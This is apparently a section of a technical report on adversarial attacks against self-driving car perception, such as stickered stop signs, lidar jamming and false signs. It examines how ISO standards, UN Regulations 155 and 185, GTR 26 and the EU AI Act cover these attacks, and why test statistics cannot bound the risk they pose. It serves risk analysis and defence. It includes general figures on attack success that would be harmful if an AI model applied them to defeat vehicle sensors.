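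Even strong disagreement between sensors rarely justifies ignoring a pedestrian. Suppose the camera's detection makes it 90% likely that someone is there, and the lidar misses only 1% of real pedestrians at that distance. If the lidar detects nothing, the probability falls to about 8%, still far above the 0.1% at which braking became the better choice in the phantom pedestrian example. If someone may be jamming the lidar, its failure to detect a pedestrian is even weaker evidence that no one is there.

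As with a suspected phantom, the car should therefore brake gently while it takes further measurements, and brake hard if the object persists or the remaining distance becomes critical. If the sensors' readings still conflict, it should treat one sensor as faulty and drive no faster than is safe with the others, or stop. None of this helps against the altered cone, because both sensors miss it and report a clear road.

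A fleet operator can also compare sensor disagreements across vehicles. If one car's camera and lidar disagree wherever it goes, it probably has a faulty or badly aligned sensor. If many cars' sensors disagree at the same junction, the cause is probably at the junction, and the operator can send someone to look.

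## What vehicle standards and regulations say about deliberate attacks

A printed pattern on a stop sign can make vehicles miss the stop, and it is hard to say who should have prepared the vehicles for it. Carmakers usually have safety engineers, who deal with accidents, and security engineers, who deal with attackers, and the two groups follow different standards. An altered sign concerns both groups because it can cause an ordinary collision that someone intended.

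Suppose the self-driving hospital shuttle and a family car both miss the sign. The car's driver assistance system responds to stop signs, but the driver stays responsible. Neither vehicle has a broken part, and nobody has tampered with their software. Several standards and regulations might require the makers to deal with this. Standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, while UN regulations bind makers in the countries that apply them.

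### Safety standards for sensors that work but misread

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken wire or a software bug. But a camera can work as designed and still miss a sign in low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the specification left something out or because a component does not perform well enough. It applies to everything from simple driver assistance to full automation.

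Under ISO 21448, low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness in the system into dangerous behaviour. Manufacturers look for such conditions, test how the vehicle responds, and improve the system or restrict its use. A sticker that makes a detector miss a stop sign seems to fit this definition, because the weakness is in the detector and the sticker exposes it.

However, the standard excludes "cybersecurity threats". It also excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. The feature-abuse exclusion fits the sticker poorly because it concerns how people use the system, and someone who alters a sign is not using the car and may never see the car.

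The standard's scope does not define what makes a threat "cyber", so it is unclear whether the sticker is a cybersecurity threat. If the attacker has to interfere with software, data links or electronics, the sticker remains an ordinary triggering condition. If any deliberate attempt to make the car's electronics produce a wrong result counts, the sticker is a cybersecurity threat and falls outside the standard.

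The broad reading has the awkward consequence that responsibility for a hazard depends on the intent of whoever caused it. If a child covers a stop sign with stickers for fun and the detector happens to miss it, the maker should consider those stickers under ISO 21448, but identical stickers placed by an attacker are someone else's responsibility, even though the camera records the same image. The dispute over McAfee's strip of tape was partly about this. Mobileye denied that the tape was an attack, but in that case the camera should handle it, just as it should handle dirt and faded paint.

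The narrow reading is more workable because it lets engineers test what the camera receives without guessing at motives. It still leaves a gap, because a safety team that follows ISO 21448 in good faith will normally test ordinary stickers, and these reveal little about a designed pattern, as in McAfee's experiments.

Two newer documents bring safety and cybersecurity closer together. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, addresses the safety of AI and machine learning in road vehicles, according to Critical Software's *The safety and security standard landscape concerning ADAS and ADS*. It covers hazards from wrong outputs of AI components, and failing to detect a sign is a wrong output whatever the cause. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on automated driving, so it applies to the shuttle but not to the family car. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes its scope as mainly safety,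 with an outline of cybersecurity considerations. ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published.

### The security standard

If a sticker on a stop sign is a cybersecurity threat, it falls most naturally under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems throughout their life. Under this standard, security engineers list what needs protecting, work out how an attacker could harm it, and rate how serious and how feasible each attack would be. They could list the correct detection of stop signs as data whose accuracy matters. But the sign is not part of the vehicle's electronics, so a team that starts from a diagram of computers, cables and radio links can easily overlook it.

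AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) includes attacks on sensors among the threats that testing under ISO/SAE 21434 should address. AUTOCRYPT sells security testing for vehicles, and the three methods it describes are an audit of the maker's compliance, tests of security software on a simulated control unit, and attempts to break real control units by sending malformed data over the vehicle's network. None of these involves showing a camera an altered sign. One vendor's practice is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it shows that sensors can be listed as in scope and still be largely absent from the tests.

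### What UN Regulation 155 covers

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), written by the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cyber security a condition of approval. It covers any car, lorry, bus, trailer or motorcycle with at least one electronic control unit, which includes both the shuttle and the family car. According to UNECE's *UN R155* (2023), 58 parties to the underlying treaty applied the regulation in 2023. The United States is not one of them.

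Some of the regulation's definitions are broad enough to cover a sticker on a sign. A threat is any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, which includes the sticker's pattern. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, which includes the detector's inability to cope with that pattern. The definition of cyber security, as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", is harder to apply because the camera is an electronic component but the sticker leaves it working normally.

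Annex 5 lists 30 general threats, with examples, that every maker must consider. None mentions changes to road signs, lane markings or anything else a camera sees along the road. The table shows the closest entries and whether the measures listed for them would help with the stop sign.

| Threat in Annex 5 | Listed measure | Would it help with an altered stop sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including false satellite navigation messages | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | No, because a painted sign carries no signature |
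| Information from an untrusted source | The same | No, for the same reason |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | No, because the attacker needs no remote access |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | No, because the attacker never touches the car |
| Falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed | Access control, and comparing data from different sources | Possibly, if a map shows the stop sign |

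The entry on sensor information gives the example of someone using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. This is the best evidence in the annex for a broad reading of "cyber", because the magnet changes the physical quantity that the sensor measures, as a sticker does for a camera, without breaking into any software. Unlike the sticker, the magnet has to be on or near the vehicle, and the annex lists it under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems.

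The annex also covers malicious messages that roadside equipment sends to vehicles by radio. If a junction broadcast a digital instruction to stop, blocking or faking it would clearly fall under Regulation 155. A painted stop sign gives the same instruction, and missing it has the same consequences, but the annex has no entry for it.

However, a maker must also consider risks that are not on the list. The regulation requires an "exhaustive risk assessment" that includes the vehicle's interactions with external systems and "any other relevant risk". If none of the listed measures is suitable, the maker must find another that is. Researchers have published attacks on stop signs since 2017, so a maker would struggle to argue that the risk is irrelevant to a car that responds to stop signs. On this reading, the makers of both vehicles have to assess the altered sign, even though the annex does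 not list it.

The list still matters in practice because an approval authority must refuse approval if the maker has ignored a threat in the annex, and such omissions are easy to find. The authority has to think of an unlisted threat itself and then judge whether it was relevant. It also tests only a sample of the maker's security measures, focusing on the risks that the maker's own assessment rated as high. If the maker rated the altered sign as a low risk, the authority may never test the defences against it.

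A low risk rating could be reasonable for attacks that hide signs, since nearly all such attempts against commercial cars failed. However, posters that made cars display false signs nearly always worked. Because the regulation requires protection in proportion to the risk, a maker that assesses "altered signs" as one risk could use the weak results for hiding signs to justify doing little about attacks that make false signs appear.

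### Monitoring a car for an attack it did not detect

After approval, Regulation 155 also requires the maker to continually monitor for attacks and new vulnerabilities, including on vehicles that customers already own. The maker must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, and must respond to serious threats within a reasonable time. These processes must continue until the last vehicle of that type has left the road.

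At least once a year, the maker must report the results to the approval authority, including any relevant new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the reports or the maker's response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the maker's security management system. The certificate otherwise expires after three years. Without a valid certificate, the maker can also lose its vehicle approvals.

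This system suits attacks on a computer, which may leave traces such as a failed login or an unexpected message, but the altered stop sign leaves no such trace. If the car stores only its detections, its log will show no stop sign, just as if the sign had fallen down or never existed. To find the attack, the maker would need to compare the log with something else, such as a map, records from other cars at the same junction, or stored images. The regulation requires a capability for forensic analysis of attacks but does not specifically require cars to keep images. It also requires the monitoring to respect the privacy of owners and drivers, which limits how much video a maker can collect.

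Family cars present a further problem because, unlike the shuttle, they have drivers, who usually correct the error. A driver who brakes for a stop sign that the car missed leaves a useful clue, but only if the maker records the mismatch between what the driver did and what the car detected.

### Automated driving under Regulation 185 and GTR 26

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of global rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26. They share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. A GTR is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada can turn into national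 law. Both sets cover the shuttle but not the family car, because the car's driver remains responsible.

Neither set of rules has yet changed what most makers must do. UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for Regulation 185. The regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within the six months that began on 30 July 2026. It will not apply in countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

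GTR 26 has no such date, because each country must go through its own lawmaking process. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, adds that a country may decide not to incorporate a GTR if it tells the forum why. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The 15 proposed topics summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, include safety cases, roadworks and crashworthiness. None is specifically about security or attacks, though the consultation runs until July 2027.

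According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both sets of rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. The authority therefore audits the maker's safety case for the stated operational design domain (ODD) and does not have to drive the shuttle past a stickered sign. Inside Global Tech reports that the audit includes checking that the maker's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

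Much depends on whether an altered stop sign is reasonably foreseeable. The general hazard is foreseeable, since people have long defaced road signs and published experiments show that some alterations defeat some detectors. A maker could argue that nobody can foresee a particular pattern, since an attacker may not have designed it yet, and that nearly all the known cases come from researchers. But makers can't foresee a particular snowfall or traffic jam either, and they still have to plan for snow and traffic.

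### The human driver as a benchmark

The rules require the shuttle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This benchmark is helpful for the altered stop sign because it applies whether an attacker, a child or the weather caused the failure. A careful driver would recognise a red octagon with a few stickers on it and stop, so a shuttle that drives through has done worse than that driver. The shuttle must also obey traffic law, which does not excuse a driver from stopping because someone has put stickers on the sign.

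The same reasoning applies to infrared light on a sign, laser pulses aimed at a lidar and false satellite signals, none of which would affect a careful human driver. The benchmark is less useful for convincing counterfeits. If someone puts up a realistic false stop sign in the middle of a fast road, a careful human driver may brake too, so the benchmark does not clearly require the shuttle to do better.

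It is also unclear how to apply the comparison with human drivers. A maker might show that the shuttle has fewer crashes than human drivers overall, even if it handles altered signs much worse. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance that describes the careful driver as a general, technology-neutral standard and expects makers to explain how they apply it. A maker could therefore argue from averages, and an authority would have to challenge that argument. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles ask the maker to show that there is no unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios". That wording focuses on individual situations, but someone still has to decide that an altered sign is relevant.

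### Draft guidance and what counts as reportable

Countries are still drafting guidance on how to apply the two sets of rules. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers ODDs, safety cases and monitoring, and divides the vehicle's performance into nominal, critical and failure situations. The altered stop sign does not clearly belong to any of these. No part of the shuttle has failed, and its software detects an ordinary street with no danger. The situation becomes critical only when another vehicle crosses the shuttle's path.

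The forum will not vote on the guidance until March 2027 at the earliest, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Makers could therefore apply for approval under Regulation 185 about two months before any guidance is agreed. A May 2026 draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), explains existing requirements but adds no new obligations. If the regulation does not require makers to consider altered signs, the guidance cannot require it either.

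According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, makers have to report critical and significant occurrences after approval. A collision at the junction would be an obvious candidate. It is less clear whether they would have to report a missed stop with no other vehicle nearby, but it is just as informative for security, because the next vehicle to miss the sign may hit someone.

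UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to change the guidance on security reports. The earlier wording covered cases in which a safety-relevant electronic control unit was "compromised". The proposal would replace this with any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit, and align the reporting with Regulation 155 where that regulation applies. A maker could then have to report a threat before anyone had used it successfully. But the new wording still refers to the control unit, so whether a maker reports a sticker that misleads the vehicle's perception would depend on whether it sees the sticker as a threat to the unit's output or considers the unit unharmed. The proposal would also delete a separate reference to manipulation of the automated driving system's control channel.

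If a maker excluded altered signs from the ODD, the problem would still fall under the reporting system, because the draft guidance also covers cases in which an automated feature operates outside its ODD. A separate proposal from UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would call this a "failure to meet the ODD conditions". Every altered sign that the shuttle passed in automated mode would then be such a failure, and the maker would have to report events that its vehicles cannot detect.

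Regulators have planned a second phase of work on the two sets of rules, with draft amendments due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the topics includes ODD descriptions, safety cases, in-service monitoring and driving systems that use a single AI model from camera to steering. It does not list deliberate attacks as a separate topic, but two of the listed topics could still help. Clearer ODD descriptions might force makers to state what they assume about signs. Japan's paper on single-model systems raises the difficulty of finding the root cause of an accident, and that difficulty would also make it harder to show that a sticker caused one.

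A British paper for the same group found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Even if everyone agreed that the regulation covered altered signs, an authority might have no set way to check whether a maker had dealt with them. The Netherlands has suggested that makers should also have a management system for AI, covering training data, testing and monitoring. This would rely on company processes instead of fixed AI tests for each product, so it would not by itself require anyone to test altered signs.

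### The EU AI Act and aviation guidance

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) describes the hazard more precisely than any of the vehicle rules. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That description fits an altered stop sign, and it does not require the attacker to interfere with an electronic component. The article also names adversarial examples as a type of attack.

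However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The EU already had detailed laws on vehicle approval, and only a few articles of the Act apply to AI in products covered by those laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing future vehicle rules. The shuttle's maker therefore has no direct duty under Article 15, but a later vehicle regulation could impose a similar one, using the definition of the attack already in the Act.

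Aviation offers another model. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, published in 2024 by the aviation safety agency EASA, describes "learning assurance", the planned work that shows a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new and difficult inputs. Under the guidance, developers should define operating conditions for the machine-learning component as well as for the whole system. That would reduce the mismatch, also found in cars, between a written operational design domain (ODD) and the images a network can handle.

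EASA's guidance also calls for the developer to identify security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. The same developer therefore has to consider both poor performance and deliberate manipulation of the component. This does not guarantee a good defence, because an image of a stickered sign would probably still fall within operating conditions defined by brightness, distance and blur. The guidance also has no legal force over road vehicles. But because a single set of objectives covers both problems, the safety and security teams have less opportunity to leave the work to each other.

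### Which regime owns the hazard

Vehicle standards and regulations are clearest about attacks that resemble conventional hacking and least clear about those that resemble ordinary wear. The table compares ISO 21448 with the threats in Annex 5 of Regulation 155. It leaves out the general duty to assess other relevant risks.

| What misleads the vehicle | ISO 21448 | Regulation 155, Annex 5 |
|---|---|---|
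| Dirt or fading on a stop sign | Covered | Not covered |
| A pattern designed to hide a stop sign | Covered on a narrow reading of "cybersecurity threats" | Not named |
| A road patch designed to bend the car's path | The same | Not named |
| Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | Probably excluded | Arguably covered as interference with sensors |
| False satellite signals | Probably excluded | Named |

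A carmaker's safety and security teams could each defensibly read these texts as excluding the altered stop sign, leaving neither team responsible for it. The safety team could exclude it because someone acted deliberately, and the security team could exclude it because no electronic component was breached. A carmaker that classifies accidents after they happen could also remove a missed sign from its evidence of ordinary performance by calling it an attack, or avoid a security report by calling it wear and tear.

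Regulation 155 is better read as requiring the maker to deal with the sign wherever the regulation applies. Its general duty on relevant risks is binding, covers both driver assistance and automated driving, and applies even though the annex lacks an example. For the shuttle, Regulation 185 will add the comparison with a careful driver. Protection is weakest for the family car in a country such as the United States, where Regulation 155 does not apply, the new rules leave out driver assistance, and the ISO standards are voluntary.

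Safety and perception engineers should do much of the work of protecting vehicles from manipulated road signs, but their analysis should include an attacker. Perception engineers who assume that nobody is searching for weaknesses will choose the wrong tests. Some might keep road signs out of security rules altogether because security engineers can authenticate a message or close a network port but have no comparable way to secure millions of public signs, and because the people who know how to improve a detector usually work on safety or perception. These reasons support giving those people much of the work, but they don't justify ignoring deliberate attacks.

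An official European risk assessment also supports including perception. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together EU member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, assessed 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles. It considers vehicle control systems, and the systems that process data and make decisions, particularly critical because attacks on them could kill people. It describes communication systems as a typical way in for attackers, largely because they are open to the public. Cameras are also open to the public, and anything in their view can affect the same decisions.

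The simplest fix would be to add an entry to Annex 5 for changes to signs, markings or other surroundings that are meant to mislead a vehicle's sensors. The entry could recommend checking sensor data against maps and other sensors, which the annex already suggests for manipulated sensor data. Countries have changed the annex before, in 2023, when all 35 parties present voted for a supplement that improved its explanations and examples of spoofing. In April 2026, Britain proposed further changes to its tables, summarised in UNECE's *UN R155* (2026), but these concern risks involving operators and digital threats such as spoofed messages and unauthorised access.

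Even if the annex listed this kind of attack, Regulation 155 would not require the maker to tell the sign's owner. It requires the maker to report to an approval authority, which may be in another country and has no power to clean or replace a stop sign. A maker could discover the altered sign, include it in its yearly report and fulfil its reporting duty while other companies' vehicles continue to miss the sign. For this kind of attack, the most urgent report is to the local road authority, on the day the maker or operator finds the sign.

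## Why test statistics do not bound the risk from a chosen attack

Regulation 155 lets a maker do less about a risk that it rates as low, so the maker of the hospital shuttle needs an estimate of how often altered signs will cause missed stops. It will probably start with its test results. Suppose the shuttle stopped at every one of a million stop signs in tests. That is good evidence about ordinary signs, but it puts no limit on how often the shuttle will miss a sign that someone has altered to defeat it.

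### What a clean record shows

If the shuttle misses a fraction p of signs, and encounters are independent, the chance that it misses none in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this leaves

p ≤ 3/n

A million clean encounters therefore limit p to 3 in a million. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. They reminded surgeons who were reporting operations without complications that a complication they had not yet seen could still happen.

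Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

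That distance is now within reach. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and add about 4 million a week. At that pace, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which is about 42 years at Waymo's current pace.

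More test miles help only if the encounters are independent, and they often aren't. If a shuttle passes the same 40 stop signs all day, a million encounters mostly repeat what the maker already knows about those signs. If the main cause of failure is something about the sign itself, such as its angle or background, the effective sample size is closer to 40, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 7%.

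The encounters also have to be a random sample of those the shuttle will meet in service. Driving more miles doesn't fix a sample that leaves out some kinds of encounter. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their calculation assumes a fixed failure rate per mile, and an attacker can change that rate.

### Average risk and adversarial risk

Test results estimate the average risk, which Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set beside a second quantity, the adversarial risk. In slightly simplified notation, the two are

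average risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

adversarial risk = E[max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)]

x is what the camera records, y is the correct answer and f is the model. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E is the average over ordinary encounters. N(x) is the set of changes an attacker could make to x. For the shuttle, it might be every arrangement of stickers that covers no more than a fifth of the sign. The first formula averages the loss over signs as they ordinarily appear, while the second averages it over the worst version of each sign that the attacker could produce.

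A low average risk does not imply a low adversarial risk. Suppose exactly one of a billion possible sticker arrangements on a sign makes the shuttle miss it. A manufacturer that tests a million arrangements at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The average risk over random arrangements is one in a billion, but the adversarial risk is 1, because an attacker who can calculate the bad arrangement will use it every time.

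RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, includes an ordinary image classifier that labels 94.78% of small photographs correctly. When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 3% of its full range, its accuracy falls to 0.0%. The attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so adversarial risk is never lower than average risk. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the gap between them boundary risk, and for this classifier it is nearly 95 percentage points. The attacks were digital, so the figure does not predict failure rates on the road, but it shows that a classifier with good average accuracy can fail completely under attack.

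A maker might attack its own model and report the result, but this can only give a lower limit on the risk. No practical search covers all of N(x), and every failure the search misses makes the model look safer than it is. When Uesato and colleagues used stronger searches on defences that had done well in earlier tests, one defence's accuracy under attack fell from 75% to less than 10%, and another's fell from 75% to zero. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be wrong.

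Evaluation has improved since then, and corrections are usually smaller. One of the leading models on RobustBench scores 75.28% against the standard set of attacks and 73.10% against the best known attack. But a safety case needs an upper limit on the risk. Only a proof, such as a certified defence, can provide that limit, and it applies only to the changes the proof covers.

### Adding attacks to the failure rate

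In service, the shuttle will meet a mixture of ordinary and attacked signs. If attackers have altered a share q of the signs it meets, and it misses a fraction a of those, its total risk per encounter is

(1 − q)p + qa

The million clean test encounters put an upper limit of 3 in a million on p but do not measure q or a. The table shows the resulting limit on total risk for different values of q and a.

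| Share of encounters attacked (q) | Limit if every attack works (a = 1) | Limit if one in ten works (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.1 in a million | 3.0 in a million |
| 3 in a million | 6 in a million | 3.3 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 103 in a million | 13 in a million |

If every attack works, an attacked share of 3 in a million doubles the limit. A fleet the size of Waymo's would have 4 million stop-sign encounters a week if its cars met one stop sign per mile, so 12 attacked encounters a week would be enough. One altered sign at a junction that the fleet's cars cross about twice a day would produce that many.

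The right value of a depends on how well the attacker has prepared. In the rooftop tests of commercial cars, an attacker who chose blindly would have succeeded about 7% of the time, but one who had first practised on the vulnerable car would have succeeded in every run. An average over published attacks therefore underestimates a for an attacker who practises. The attacker can also choose where to attack, and a missed stop at a busy junction does more harm than one on an empty street.

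The formula also shows why a maker might hesitate to harden its models. The usual method, training them on attacked images, tends to make them less accurate on ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and type of attack.

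The most robust model on a common dataset labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary model. If attacks always fool the ordinary model, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. Few people would expect attackers to alter 7% of road signs. Road sign detectors may lose less accuracy than these classifiers, and errors caused by attacks may do more harm than ordinary errors, but a manufacturer still can't judge whether the added robustness justifies the lost accuracy without a rough estimate of q, the share of images that attackers alter.

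The maker could count encounters in service instead of tests. A random sample of real journeys includes whatever attacks are happening, so a million service encounters without a missed stop would limit the whole sum, (1 − q)p + qa, to 3 in a million. That is much better evidence than a test track can give. But the maker would have to find out about every missed stop, and a missed stop doesn't show up in a log that has no record of the sign. The limit also covers only the attackers who were active while the data was collected.

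### Reweighting old tests

Engineers often correct test results for a change in conditions. Suppose snow covered 1% of the signs in the shuttle's tests but will cover 5% in a new city. The maker can count each snowy test five times and each of the others slightly less than once, then recalculate the failure rate. In general, each test x gets the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in service)/(frequency of x in tests)

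The method, known as importance weighting, needs some examples of every condition. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that it gives the correct risk when the old data cover everything that occurs in service. If service also contains inputs that never occur in the old data, the estimate is always too low for any model.

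The shuttle's old tests contain no attacked signs to count more heavily, so reweighting them yields (1 − q)p and leaves out qa. If 3 in a million encounters involve a successful attack, the maker would calculate a limit of just under 3 in a million when the correct limit is 6 in a million.

Wear and litter might produce any sticker pattern by accident, in which case its weight would exist but be of no use. If the pattern arises naturally once in a thousand trillion encounters and an attacker makes it appear 3 times in a million, its weight is 3 billion. A sample of a million tests will almost certainly not contain it, so the calculation gives the same result as if the pattern could never arise naturally.

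Fang and colleagues repaired the method by splitting a small sample from the new conditions into inputs that resemble the old data and inputs that don't, and using the second group directly. This works for snow, which can be photographed, and would work for an attack the manufacturer has already found. It can't work for a future attack, because there is no sample to collect yet.

### A bound that is true but gives little help

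There is also a way to limit the risk in service without any examples of the new inputs. It uses the total variation distance, one of several measures of the difference between two sets of conditions in Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*. If P describes the conditions in tests and S those in service, the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event E:

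TV(P, S) = max over E of |P(E) − S(E)|

As long as the right answer for a given image stays the same, the risk in service cannot exceed the risk in tests by more than this distance:

risk in service ≤ risk in tests + TV(P, S)

For the shuttle, this holds for any attack, including one that nobody has invented. If the altered signs never occur in tests, the event "this sign has been altered" has probability 0 in tests and q in service, and the distance is exactly q. The limit on total risk is then p + q, which is practically the same as assuming that every attack works. The maker no longer has to estimate a, but the argument now depends entirely on q, and the test results contain no information about q.

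For ordinary shifts, the bound is usually far too cautious. Suppose the maker fits a new camera that makes every image slightly bluer. Every image would then differ from those in the tests, so the distance could be close to 1 and the bound would not rule out the shuttle missing every sign, although it might miss hardly any more than before. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) attributes this pessimism to the assumption that a model's errors could fall on any set of inputs. A slight blue tint has no particular tendency to produce images that the model gets wrong. An attacker looks for exactly those images, so the assumption is about right for a chosen attack.

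### One altered sign and a whole fleet

Since q counts encounters, it depends on more than the number of attackers. If s altered signs are in place, fleet cars pass each of them k times on average before someone removes it, and the fleet has N encounters in total, then

q = sk/N

Suppose one altered sign stands for three days at a junction that the fleet's cars cross 50 times a day, giving 150 attacked encounters. In a week with 4 million encounters, q is about 38 in a million, and if every car misses the sign, the limit on total risk rises from 3 to about 40 in a million. A larger fleet doesn't reduce q, because k grows along with N. Removing the sign after three hours instead of three days would cut q by a factor of 24, but this requires someone to notice the sign within that time.

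Cars with the same software would probably all make the same mistake at this sign, whereas human drivers would not. Cars already share ordinary faults in this way. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo issued the recall after several of its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A single outside event can also affect many cars at once. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that Waymo's cars caused traffic chaos during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

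Clustered failures also weaken the 3/n limit. The 150 missed stops in the example all have one cause, and a fleet could go years without such a cluster and then have 150 failures in three days.

### Cones, eggs and broken windows

Researchers carried out nearly all the known attacks with stickers, patches and lasers, so there is no record from which to calculate q for altered signs. The closest evidence comes from people who interfere with robotaxis in simpler ways. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car, and put cones on Waymo and Cruise vehicles while the state was deciding whether to let both companies expand.

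Some of the hostility came from the cars' own behaviour. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) includes comments from residents who had seen driverless cars run a stop sign or park in a bus stop and called them erratic and unpredictable. The share of encounters that people interfere with may therefore rise after a fleet performs badly for reasons other than interference, so q may not be independent of p.

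Someone has since used cones against Waymo's cars in Denver, where the company began carrying passengers in September 2026. By late November, police believed that one man had thrown eggs at the cars about 30 times. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he pulled in front of them and sometimes boxed them in with cones, which the cars treat as marking a closed area. His own car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to ride-hailing drivers, so he may see robotaxis as a threat to his income, but nobody has confirmed a motive.

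Other attacks have been more violent. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) describes an arrest in July after a bystander filmed a man attacking a driverless car. The same month, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that vandalism in San Francisco had left a passenger trapped in a dangerous situation. People have also set robotaxis on fire and slashed their tyres.

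Only the cones resemble the attacks in this report, and even they are real objects that the cars are right to avoid. The incidents show that some people want to stop robotaxis and will risk arrest to do it, but not that these people would calculate a sticker pattern or want a car to run a stop sign and hit someone. A person who does want that may leave no public trace until the attack works.

The Denver case also shows how poorly a count of incidents can predict future ones. If the 30 incidents had been independent, the expected number for a similar period would lie between about 20 and 43, with 95% confidence. If one man was responsible for all of them, the only independent event was his decision to start, and the same confidence level gives an expected number of attackers between 0.03 and 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. The incidents could end if the police stopped him, or triple if two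 people imitated him.

Even the count of incidents may be incomplete. The Denver prosecutor's office said that no crime seemed to have occurred because the eggs did no damage, although Waymo put its costs at around $2,000. Officials were still looking for a legal way to stop the man responsible. A manufacturer that estimated interference from crime figures could miss all 30 incidents, even though the cars have many cameras.

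### Why a quiet past is weak evidence

If nobody had altered a sign to mislead Waymo's cars in all their 270 million miles, the 3/n formula would put the upper bound on the rate at one attack per 90 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, that still allows more than two attacks a year, each of which could affect many cars. This is the best case, because it assumes that attackers will keep behaving as they have so far.

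A published method makes an attack easier for everyone who reads about it, and news of a successful attack shows that the effort is worthwhile. The attack rate, q, and the success rate, a, appear as separate quantities in the formula for total risk, but q will probably rise once people learn that a is high. A low attack rate from a period when most attacks failed is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after someone found a reliable method. Attack rates can also change quickly. Airlines' reports of satellite navigation spoofing, for example, nearly tripled in two years.

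Unlike snow, attackers also change their behaviour in response to defences. If the maker retrains its detector to resist one pattern, some attackers will give up, but others may switch to another pattern or to the lidar, and the old figures for q and a will not describe their attacks.

### Crime rates and insurance

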